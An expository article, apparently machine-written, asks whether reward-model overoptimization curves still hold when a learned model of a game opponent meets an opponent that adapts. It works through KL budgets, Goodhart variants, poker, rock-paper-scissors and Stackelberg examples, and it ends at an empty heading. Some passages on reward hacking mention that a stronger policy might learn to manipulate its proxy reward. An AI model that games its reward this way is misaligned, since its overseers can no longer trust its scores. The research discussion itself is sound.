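# Do overoptimization curves hold when the modeled opponent adapts?

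## Overoptimization curves for fixed reward models

In machine learning, overoptimization is the loss of true performance caused by optimizing an imperfect measure of it too far. The best-studied case involves reward models, neural networks that developers train to predict which of two answers from a language model a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but past some point their true quality falls while the predicted score keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed that this rise and fall follows a curve regular enough that fitting it to part of the data predicts the rest.

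A reward model is a learned model of human judgment. A program that plays poker or negotiates a price may learn a model of another agent and optimize its own play against that model. Such programs are common. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, cites earlier reviews for poker, negotiation and commercial video games. A learned model of another agent is also imperfect, so optimizing against it might produce the same hump. However, it is much less clear whether the curve keeps its shape or can be predicted, because the other agent may respond, learn or deceive, while a reward model stays fixed during optimization.

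### Terms

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is the proxy score, which the team can measure and select on. It stands in for the gold score, which is how well a player actually plays. With a reward model, the proxy score is the predicted rating of an answer, and the gold score is the rating the answer deserves.

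A policy gives the probability that a system will choose each possible output. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an optimized policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that π produces, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that starts by choosing between two answers with equal probability, and ends by giving the first answer 90 percent of the time, has moved 0.37 nats. If it always gives the first answer, it has moved log 2, or 0.69 nats. A divergence budget is an upper limit on the KL divergence, so a budget of 0.3 nats would rule out the 90 percent policy.

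Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to use such a budget. The system draws n answers from the starting policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest. The usual formula for the resulting divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and not always its exact value. For example, the coin-flip policy has only two possible answers, so best-of-n can never move it more than 0.69 nats, however large n is.

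The remaining terms come from game theory and can be illustrated with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The modeler is the player who builds a model of the other and optimizes against it. Suppose the modeler watches an opponent and estimates that they play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This estimate is an opponent model. The modeler's best response is the strategy that earns the most against the model, which here is to play paper every round, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose each move with equal probability, and neither gains anything on average.

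Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), whose poker system *StratFormer* models its opponents, define it as a best-responding opponent's payoff minus that opponent's equilibrium payoff. The rock-heavy strategy has an exploitability of 0.25. Always playing paper gains the modeler 0.25 points per round against that strategy but has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who notices can play scissors every time and win a point per round.

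### The 2022 experiment

Measuring the true quality of heavily optimized answers takes many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of human raters. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, as the true quality of each answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They did this with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. They never retrained a proxy on new comparisons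 during a run.

They set the starting policy's average score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

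Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and substituting this value into the formula gives the peak's height. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
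| d at which all gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at that point, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

The predicted peak is much more sensitive to errors in the coefficients for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. If α/β is 3 and a researcher overestimates it by 10 percent, the predicted KL divergence at the peak is 21 percent too high for best-of-n and 82 percent too high for reinforcement learning, where the ratio appears in an exponent. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning form also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the starting policy.

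The best evidence for the best-of-n curve is a forecast. The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This sixtyfold increase in samples raises d, the variable in the formula, only from about 2.4 to about 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted the curve at low divergence and extended it to higher values, but this was not a comparable forecast because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the form.

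For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, along roughly logarithmic trends, so one can estimate the peak for a proxy that nobody has trained yet. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The trends with training data size were messier, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The researchers also did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score the optimizer works on directly.

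The curves are this regular only when averaged over many prompts. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The proxy score rose from −0.19 to 0.95 without ever falling, but the gold scores on this one question do not form a smooth hump.

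*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same hump for methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, under seven different strengths of the KL constraint, and used GPT-4's verdicts on the summaries as the gold score. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the loosest constraints, performance often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for the hump is stronger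 than the evidence for either formula.

### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, so the tallest basketball recruits play less well than their height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's intervention changes the relationship, as when a wind farm slows the wind that its builders had measured. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse.

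Gao and colleagues interpret their two coefficients in these terms. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gold score rises with the proxy score at a rate of Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. The rate is always positive, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall, and hence most of β, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. β shrinks smoothly as proxies get larger, which is consistent with this interpretation, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanisms from one another.

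The distribution of the error matters as well as its size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether extreme optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, with long tails favoring harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the gold score plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n can never hurt. The same paper summarizes the possibilities that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out for methods that select among sampled answers. Besides the familiar hump, the gold score may rise throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. A fixed proxy therefore does not guarantee a hump, which is an empirical finding about the errors that trained reward models tend to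 have.

### KL divergence as a yardstick

For any one optimization method, gold reward follows a clear trend as KL divergence from the starting policy grows, but KL divergence does not work for comparing methods, even with the same proxy and gold models. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage, both while gold reward was rising and after it began to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the last, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

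A more basic reason is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as swapping one synonym for another, which adds divergence without moving either score. A small, well-aimed change can move the scores while adding little divergence. A budget of 10 nats therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of pressure on the proxy.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning much more similar, but they still do not coincide. Reinforcement learning begins with a wider gap between the scores and then reaches a higher gold peak. For best-of-n alone, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues for a different measure of distance, which counts only the probability an optimized policy places on outputs in excess of some fixed multiple of their starting probability. A curve fitted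 to one optimization method is of little use for predicting the results of another, and this limitation also applies when the curves are extended to games.

### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain in gold score grows as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

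Their argument treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy with a budget of K nats of divergence from one that ignores rewards can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves. The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M distinct answers and give no information about the others. At best, the policy picks the top answer among those it has information on, and the largest of m draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. If each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt, the bound is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve gains of the same order as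 the bounds. In practice, the budget should grow with log(pM), because a smaller one leaves useful data unused and a larger one invites overoptimization.

On this account, adding data helps only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the best n up to 8,192 and recorded the gold score at that peak. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores, against 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to distinguish from the square-root form. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square-root form did significantly better. It also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized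 version of reinforcement learning. The real gold scores were visibly skewed, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the assumption that they follow a bell curve.

This law levels off where the 2022 curves turn down. The proofs use an ideal proxy, which assigns each answer its expected gold reward given the data, and a policy that maximizes such a proxy never does worse with a larger budget. A decline requires a proxy that falls short of this ideal, and the law does not describe how steep the decline will be.

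It also assumes that whoever selects the pairs for comparison has no information about the rewards and does not know which answers will later be relevant. Which answers turn out to be relevant must also be independent of the rewards and the data. These assumptions are reasonable for a fixed batch of preference labels. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, where earlier results guide later comparisons, to future work. In a game, the modeler learns from moves that the opponent chose. An opponent who knows what those moves will reveal and how the modeler will use them breaks these assumptions.

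### Where the doubt comes from

Gao and colleagues describe adversarial Goodhart as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, and they judged the models in their experiment too weak to do it. They warn that the scaling laws may break down once models become strong enough, and they advise caution in extrapolating them. They also raise the possibility of "phase changes," meaning abrupt shifts that a smooth trend fitted to weaker systems would not predict.

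Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the worry to opponent models explicitly. An agent that acts among others needs some model of them, even if the model only treats their behavior as noise. Any such model is simpler than what it represents, and so it is open to the same overoptimization failures as any other proxy. Manheim lists five ways in which things can go wrong among several agents:

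- Accidental steering: agents jointly push a system past a point that none of them would have reached alone, as when fishing fleets in separate regions together collapse a fish population.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with one another.
- Adversarial optimization: an opponent uses its own model of the victim to seek out the cases that the victim's model handles badly. A chess engine may steer toward the openings its rival plays worst.
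- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence in the data the victim learns from, or hides true evidence. Some traders post orders they intend to cancel, to lure others into buying or selling.
- Goal co-option: an opponent tampers with the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on.

Of the failure modes Manheim lists, adversarial optimization and input spoofing are the most relevant to a modeler in a two-player game. Manheim supports the list with toy models and examples from markets and games, and does not measure how performance changes with optimization in any of them. The list is a reason to expect trouble, but it leaves open whether the curve would have a steeper hump, have a shifted one or not be stable.

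"Adversarial" also means different things in these works. For Gao and colleagues, the policy being optimized manipulates the proxy. In a game, the modeler does the optimizing, and the modeled opponent manipulates the modeler. For example, a poker player who knows that a rival is keeping statistics can bluff clumsily in small pots in order to get called in a large one. Manheim and Garrabrant's original definition, in which an agent with goals other than the optimizer's causes the collapse, fits the poker case better than the reward model case.

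A stronger policy in the 2022 experiment might have learned to fool the proxy, but the gold model would still have given any particular answer the same score. The researchers could write R as a function of d because these scores were fixed. In a game, the gold score is the modeler's payoff against the actual opponent. It changes whenever the opponent's strategy changes, so a modeler who measures it twice at the same d can get two different numbers.

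## What carries over when the model is of a fixed opponent

When the opponent never changes, like a poker program with frozen weights, optimizing against a model of it is the same mathematical problem as optimizing against a reward model. The true payoff then follows a smooth curve.

### Why the curve is smooth

Let π(a) be the probability that the modeler takes action a, and let u(a) be the average payoff of that action against the opponent's actual strategy. Because the opponent's strategy is fixed, each u(a) is a fixed number, and the modeler's true payoff is

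V = Σ π(a)u(a).

Against a fixed opponent, the modeler's expected payoff is linear in its policy. Shifting one percentage point of probability from one action to another changes the payoff by the same amount, whatever policy the modeler starts from. The same is true in a game with many turns if an "action" means a complete plan for the whole game.

The modeler does not know u(a) and works with û(a), the payoff that the opponent model predicts. The most efficient way to spend a divergence budget is to multiply the starting probability of each action by exp(λû(a)) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. At λ = 0 the policy is unchanged, and a larger λ means harder optimization. No other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher modeled payoff. From the general formulas in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, it follows that as λ grows,

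- the true payoff changes at the rate Cov(u, û), and
- the KL divergence changes at the rate λVar(û),

where the covariance and variance are those under the current policy. Both vary smoothly with λ, and the divergence always grows unless the model rates every action the same. The true payoff rises as long as the actions with higher modeled payoffs really do tend to be better, among the actions the modeler currently plays. Any peak comes where that covariance crosses zero.

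Close to the starting policy, the algebra also gives the form of the curve. The square root d of the KL divergence is proportional to λ there, so the gain in true payoff is approximately αd − βd² for some constants α and β. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to best-of-n sampling. Near the start, the formula doesn't depend on any special property of reward models, since almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola over a short enough stretch. The algebra does not explain why the formula still worked at 10 nats.

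### A three-action example

Suppose a poker player can bluff big, bet modestly or check, and starts by choosing these 5, 45 and 50 percent of the time. The opponent model predicts payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. The true payoffs are −1, 1 and 0, because the opponent calls big bluffs more often than the model predicts.

| λ | KL (nats) | Probability of a big bluff | Modeled payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
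| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.86 | 1.85 | −0.71 |

The true payoff peaks at 0.44 when λ is about 0.56 and the KL divergence is 0.06 nats, and the gain is gone by 0.22 nats. In the limit, the player bluffs every hand and loses a point each time, at a divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats. At first, optimization mostly replaces checks with modest bets, which the model correctly ranks higher. Later, few checks remain, and bluffs replace the bets. A parabola in d that matches the slope and curvature at the start puts the peak at 0.09 nats instead of 0.06, so the approximation is rough even in this small game.

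Whether there is a peak depends on where the model errs. If the model is right about the bluff and the bet but predicts a payoff of 2 for checking, the true payoff falls immediately, from 0.40 toward 0. If its only mistake is to predict 3 for the modest bet, the ranking is still correct, and the true payoff rises to 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through a similar case with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, the true score under this kind of tilting climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at λ = 20. If the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true score declines from the start.

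The curve can also turn more than once, even against a fixed opponent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* states that it has at most one turning point for any bounded reward, but the proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with λ. A game with four actions gives a counterexample. Suppose the modeled payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the true payoffs are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the starting probabilities are proportional to 1, 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. As λ grows, the policy concentrates on each action in turn. The true payoff is 0.09 at the start, 0.83 at λ = 4.6 and 0.17 at λ = 9.2, and then it climbs toward 1. A hump fitted to the first part of this curve would predict the rest badly.

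### Small errors cost little

When the opponent is fixed, a nearly correct model cannot lead to a large loss. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives the argument. Let M be the largest absolute payoff in the game and N the number of strategies the opponent can choose from. If the model's probability for each strategy is within ε/(MN) of the true probability, then the modeled payoff of any policy is within ε of its true payoff, because each of the N errors is multiplied by a payoff no larger than M.

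The modeler earns at most 2ε less than someone who knows the opponent perfectly. The modeler's policy actually earns at least its modeled payoff minus ε. That modeled payoff is at least as high as the modeled payoff of the true best response, which is within ε of what the true best response actually earns. An overoptimization curve can therefore fall by at most 2ε from its peak to its end, because the peak cannot be higher than the best possible payoff and a policy optimized without limit ends within 2ε of that payoff.

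The modeler's policy may still change completely. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the model gives an opponent's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, but the true values are 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34. The modeler plays paper every round when scissors would be best. On average, paper loses 0.02 points per round and scissors would gain 0.02, so the modeler scores 0.04 points per round less than it could.

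Uncertainty about a fixed opponent is also easy to handle in a single round. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a policy's expected payoff against a distribution of possible opponents equals its payoff against the average opponent in that distribution. For example, a modeler who thinks the opponent is equally likely to always play rock or always play paper can treat them as a player who plays each half the time.

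The bound is much weaker in large games. In a game with many turns, N is the number of complete plans, which is so large that the required accuracy is unattainable. *Optimizing the Score* gives a different bound that uses the divergence budget instead of the model's accuracy. If the model's errors û(a) − u(a) all lie in an interval of width W, the gap between modeled and true payoff can grow by at most W√(KL/2). In the poker example W is 3, so the gap can grow by at most 0.52 at the peak, and it actually grows by 0.17. The bound holds however the errors are distributed, but it does not guarantee that the true payoff improves.

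### Search against models of human players

The nearest measurements come from programs that play board games using a model of human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a neural network that imitates human moves. A search algorithm then looks for better moves, with a penalty for KL divergence from the imitation network. In piKL-hedge, the version for simultaneous-move games, each player maximizes expected payoff minus a penalty weight times the KL divergence. If the estimated payoffs are held constant, the solution is the exponential tilt described above with a penalty weight of 1/λ, so a heavy penalty means a small divergence budget.

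For chess, the researchers used Maia1900, a network trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained their own network on professional games. They varied c_puct, a search setting that controls how strongly the program favors the imitation network's moves. At each value, they measured how often the program's top choice matched the human move and how often the program beat the imitation network over 1,000 games.

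| c_puct | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves matched | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 (strongest pull) | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 (weakest pull) | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

Intermediate regularization predicts human moves better than either end of the range. The differences are small, but the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less. Strong players plan ahead, so a little search makes the program more like them, while a lot of search finds moves that people would not play. The best setting was 5 when the network imitated players rated around 1100 or 1500, and 2 when it imitated players rated around 1900.

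Playing strength has no such peak. The win rate, which is the program's true payoff against a fixed opponent, kept rising as the pull weakened. One likely reason is that a good chess move is good against almost anyone, so its value depends little on the details of the opponent model. The peak in the table is therefore in resemblance to humans and is not an example of overoptimized payoff.

The opponent model matters more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version, they cannot exchange messages. Jacob and colleagues had each program play 700 games of it against six copies of the imitation network, where an equal share of the score would be 14.3 percent. Regularized search with a penalty weight of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With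 a weight of 0.001, it beat unregularized search by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction accuracy, so an intermediate penalty did score higher than either extreme here.

However, the advantage over unregularized search is modest. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the regularized version with a weight of 0.001 scored 32.9 percent and an unregularized version scored 31.3 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The imitation network scored 7.9 percent, so nearly all of the gain over imitation came from optimizing at all, and optimizing too far lowered the score only slightly.

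These searches also differ from the simple case in how they model opponents. In piKL-hedge, the simulated opponents choose their own best moves under the same kind of penalty, so the program is not responding to a fixed prediction of what they will do. BRBot is a cleaner example. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained it as an approximate best response to the imitation network, with no penalty on its own play and against opponents that simply imitated humans. They compared it with two versions of Diplodocus, a program that assumes its opponents vary in how closely they stick to human habits and that plays under a very light penalty itself.

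In a pool of other programs, BRBot scored 18 percent and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to BRBot overfitting the imitation network, which makes blunders that people seldom make. The difference was smaller in a tournament with one program and six people in each game, where BRBot scored 23 percent and the Diplodocus versions scored 26 and 27 percent. Each program played 50 of these games and had a standard error of 4 points, so the results do not clearly separate them. BRBot also differs from Diplodocus in how it models others and how freely it optimizes, so the gap is hard to attribute to overoptimization alone.

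The people in that tournament could adapt, but they did not know which player was the program, so they had little chance to study it. Later work has mostly returned to fixed opponents. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model toward the piKL objective. The model scored 23.0 percent in a pool of fixed programs, against 20.8 percent for Cicero, an earlier Diplomacy system from Meta. That comparison between agents does not show how the score changes with the penalty weight. None of these experiments varies the budget against an opponent who can adapt to each setting.

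### What the fixed case assumes

The smooth curve, and the practice of fitting and extrapolating it, depend on three assumptions:

- The true target is the same at every budget. Each u(a) stays constant while λ changes.
- Testing does not change the target. The modeler can try one budget, then another, and treat both results as points on the same curve.
- Nobody chose the training data to mislead the modeler. The model may be wrong, but its errors are not there because someone profits from them.

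All three hold for a frozen reward model trained on an ordinary batch of comparisons. An adaptive opponent can break any of them. If the opponent responds to the modeler's policy, the payoffs u(a) themselves depend on λ, and the rate of change of the true payoff becomes

Cov(u, û) + Σ π(a) · du(a)/dλ.

The added term measures how much the opponent's response to a slightly harder push helps or hurts the modeler. Experiments against a frozen opponent give no information about this term.

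The economist Robert Lucas made the general form of this argument in 1976, about governments that use statistical models to choose economic policy. Such models describe how people behaved under past policies. But people adjust their behavior to the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships the model has estimated. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. Policymakers could not rely on raising inflation to lower unemployment, because people came to expect the inflation and acted accordingly.

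Lucas argued that a model could describe the old relationship perfectly and forecast well in the short run, yet give no useful guidance about a policy that would change the relationship. Likewise, each divergence budget gives the modeler a different policy, so results at low budgets may describe behavior that the opponent has abandoned at high ones. Economists responded to the Lucas critique by modeling people's goals and constraints and deriving from these how people would behave under each policy. An overoptimization curve could therefore still be regular against an adaptive opponent, provided that the way the opponent responds to each policy is stable.

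### Three curves for an adaptive opponent

With a fixed opponent there is only one true payoff to plot at each budget. With an adaptive opponent there are at least three:

- Frozen payoff: what the modeler earns against a copy of the opponent saved before the modeler began to exploit it.
- Settled payoff: what the modeler earns per round once the opponent has finished responding to the new policy.
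- Accumulated payoff: the modeler's total over the whole match, including the time the opponent spends adapting.

The frozen and settled payoffs can be very different even when the model is perfect. Suppose the modeler knows exactly the strategy of the earlier opponent, who plays rock half the time. The modeler starts by playing each move equally often and tilts toward paper until it plays paper 4/7 of the time, rock 2/7 and scissors 1/7. The KL divergence is then only 0.14 nats, and the frozen payoff is 0.11 points per round. An opponent who notices the change will play scissors every time, which makes the settled payoff −0.29. As the budget grows from zero, the frozen payoff rises smoothly from 0 toward 0.25 and the settled payoff falls smoothly from 0 toward −1, so neither curve has a hump.

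The accumulated payoff also depends on how fast the opponent adapts and how long the match lasts. Over 100 rounds at this budget, the modeler finishes 5 points behind if the opponent switches to scissors after 60 rounds, breaks even if the switch comes after about 73, and finishes about 3 points ahead if it comes after 80.

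## Opponents that counter-exploit

The most extreme adaptive opponent sees the modeler's policy and immediately plays a best response to it. It counter-exploits the modeler by profiting from the weaknesses that the modeler opens up in trying to exploit it. Because the response is instant, only the settled payoff matters among the three curves. The modeler is the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

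Few real opponents are this fast or capable. However, the mathematics is simple, and no opponent can do the modeler more harm in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Kinks in zero-sum games

Let u(a, b) be the modeler's payoff when the modeler plays a and the opponent plays b. For any fixed b, the average payoff is linear in the modeler's policy, as it was against a fixed opponent. In a zero-sum game, a best-responding opponent picks the b that makes this average as low as possible, so the modeler's true payoff is

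V(π) = min over b of Σ π(a)u(a, b).

The graph of the minimum of several straight lines is made of straight segments. Its slope changes abruptly wherever the opponent switches from one reply to another, but the graph doesn't jump there because the two lines cross at that point.

In the earlier model, a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time. Suppose the modeler starts from equal play, then switches to playing paper with probability t and the equal mixture otherwise. The modeled payoff is 0.25t, but a best-responding opponent plays scissors, so the true payoff is −t. For small t, the KL divergence from equal play is about t², so its square root d is about t. The modeled payoff is then about 0.25d and the true payoff about −d. The true payoff doesn't improve even at first, because equal play is the equilibrium, and leaving an equilibrium of a zero-sum game can never help against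 a best responder.

A peak appears if the modeler starts somewhere else. Suppose the modeler initially plays paper 1/6 of the time and rock and scissors 5/12 of the time each. The opponent's best response is rock, and the modeler loses 0.25 points per round. As the modeler plays more paper and less rock and scissors, the loss shrinks linearly to zero at the equal mixture. Past that point, the opponent switches to scissors, and the modeler's payoff falls at the same rate as it rose.

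This curve is shaped like a tent, which makes it harder to extrapolate than a rounded hump. Gao and colleagues' fits work because the gold score levels off gradually before it falls, so early data contain information about the peak. On the rising side of a tent, every measurement lies on the same straight line, and extending that line predicts further improvement. In a large game, the opponent has so many possible replies that the curve may have many small corners and look smooth, but this is not guaranteed.

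A limit on KL divergence also limits the damage. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. When the policy moves by a given KL divergence, its average payoff against any one reply changes by at most W√(KL/2), so its worst-case payoff also changes by at most that much. In rock-paper-scissors, W is 2, so a modeler who leaves the equilibrium with a budget of 0.02 nats loses at most 0.2 points per round on average, whatever the opponent does.

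### Jumps in other games

This guarantee holds only in zero-sum games. An opponent switches between two replies at a point where both are equally good for the opponent. In a zero-sum game they are then equally good for the modeler too, but in other games one may be much worse for the modeler.

In the following game the leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

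| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the leader starts by playing U and D equally often. The follower earns 0.5 on average from L and 1 from R, so it always plays R, and a model trained on this behavior will predict R. The leader earns 1 point more from U than from D whatever the follower does, so optimizing against this model, or against any other fixed prediction, raises q, the probability that the leader plays U.

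The follower earns q from L and 2(1 − q) from R, so it switches to L once q passes 2/3. The leader's payoff is 3 + q before the switch and 1 + q after it, so it drops from 3.67 to 1.67 at a point only 0.057 nats from even play.

| Probability of U | KL (nats) | Modeled payoff | True payoff, exact best responder | True payoff, noisy follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.49 |
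| 0.60 | 0.020 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.36 |
| 0.66 | 0.052 | 3.66 | 3.66 | 2.76 |
| 0.68 | 0.066 | 3.68 | 1.68 | 2.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.193 | 3.80 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Up to the edge, the model predicts the follower perfectly and the true payoff equals the modeled one. More observations of the follower at low values of q would not reveal the drop in true payoff past the edge. The leader could predict it only by knowing the follower's payoffs, the remedy economists adopted after the Lucas critique.

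The leader's best policy is right next to the worst one in this range. At q = 2/3, the follower is indifferent, and the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie. Columbia University's *Lecture Note 16: Stackelberg Games* shows that if ties go the leader's way, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. Here that means 3.67 instead of 2. A guest lecture at Duke University gives a similar example in which an officer chooses where to patrol and a vandal responds. The officer's payoff approaches 3.5 as the patrols approach an even split from one side. With the same payoffs, it is close to 1.5 just past that split.

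A leader who is unsure of the follower's exact payoffs should therefore stop short of the edge. If the leader stops where the follower still prefers R by 0.1 points, q is 0.633 and the leader's payoff is 3.63. That is 0.03 points less than at the edge, but it avoids a possible loss of 2 points.

Noise in the follower's choices turns the jump into a slope. A common way to represent such noise is the logit rule, under which the follower plays R with probability

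P(R) = 1/(1 + exp(−κ(2 − 3q))),

where 2 − 3q is the follower's advantage from playing R and κ measures how sensitive the follower is to payoffs. The leader then earns 1 + q + 2P(R). The last column of the table uses κ = 10. The payoff now peaks at q = 0.53, only 0.002 nats from the start, and falls steeply but continuously before recovering a little.

The follower's probability of playing R drops from 90 to 10 percent as q rises across an interval about 1.46/κ wide. For κ = 10, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.74, and a leader who tests a few values of q can see the decline begin. For κ = 100, it is only 0.015 wide, so a leader who raises q in steps of 0.05 would see a jump. Although the curve is smooth in both cases, the leader gets a useful early warning only if the follower makes enough mistakes near the threshold.

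### How brittle best responses are

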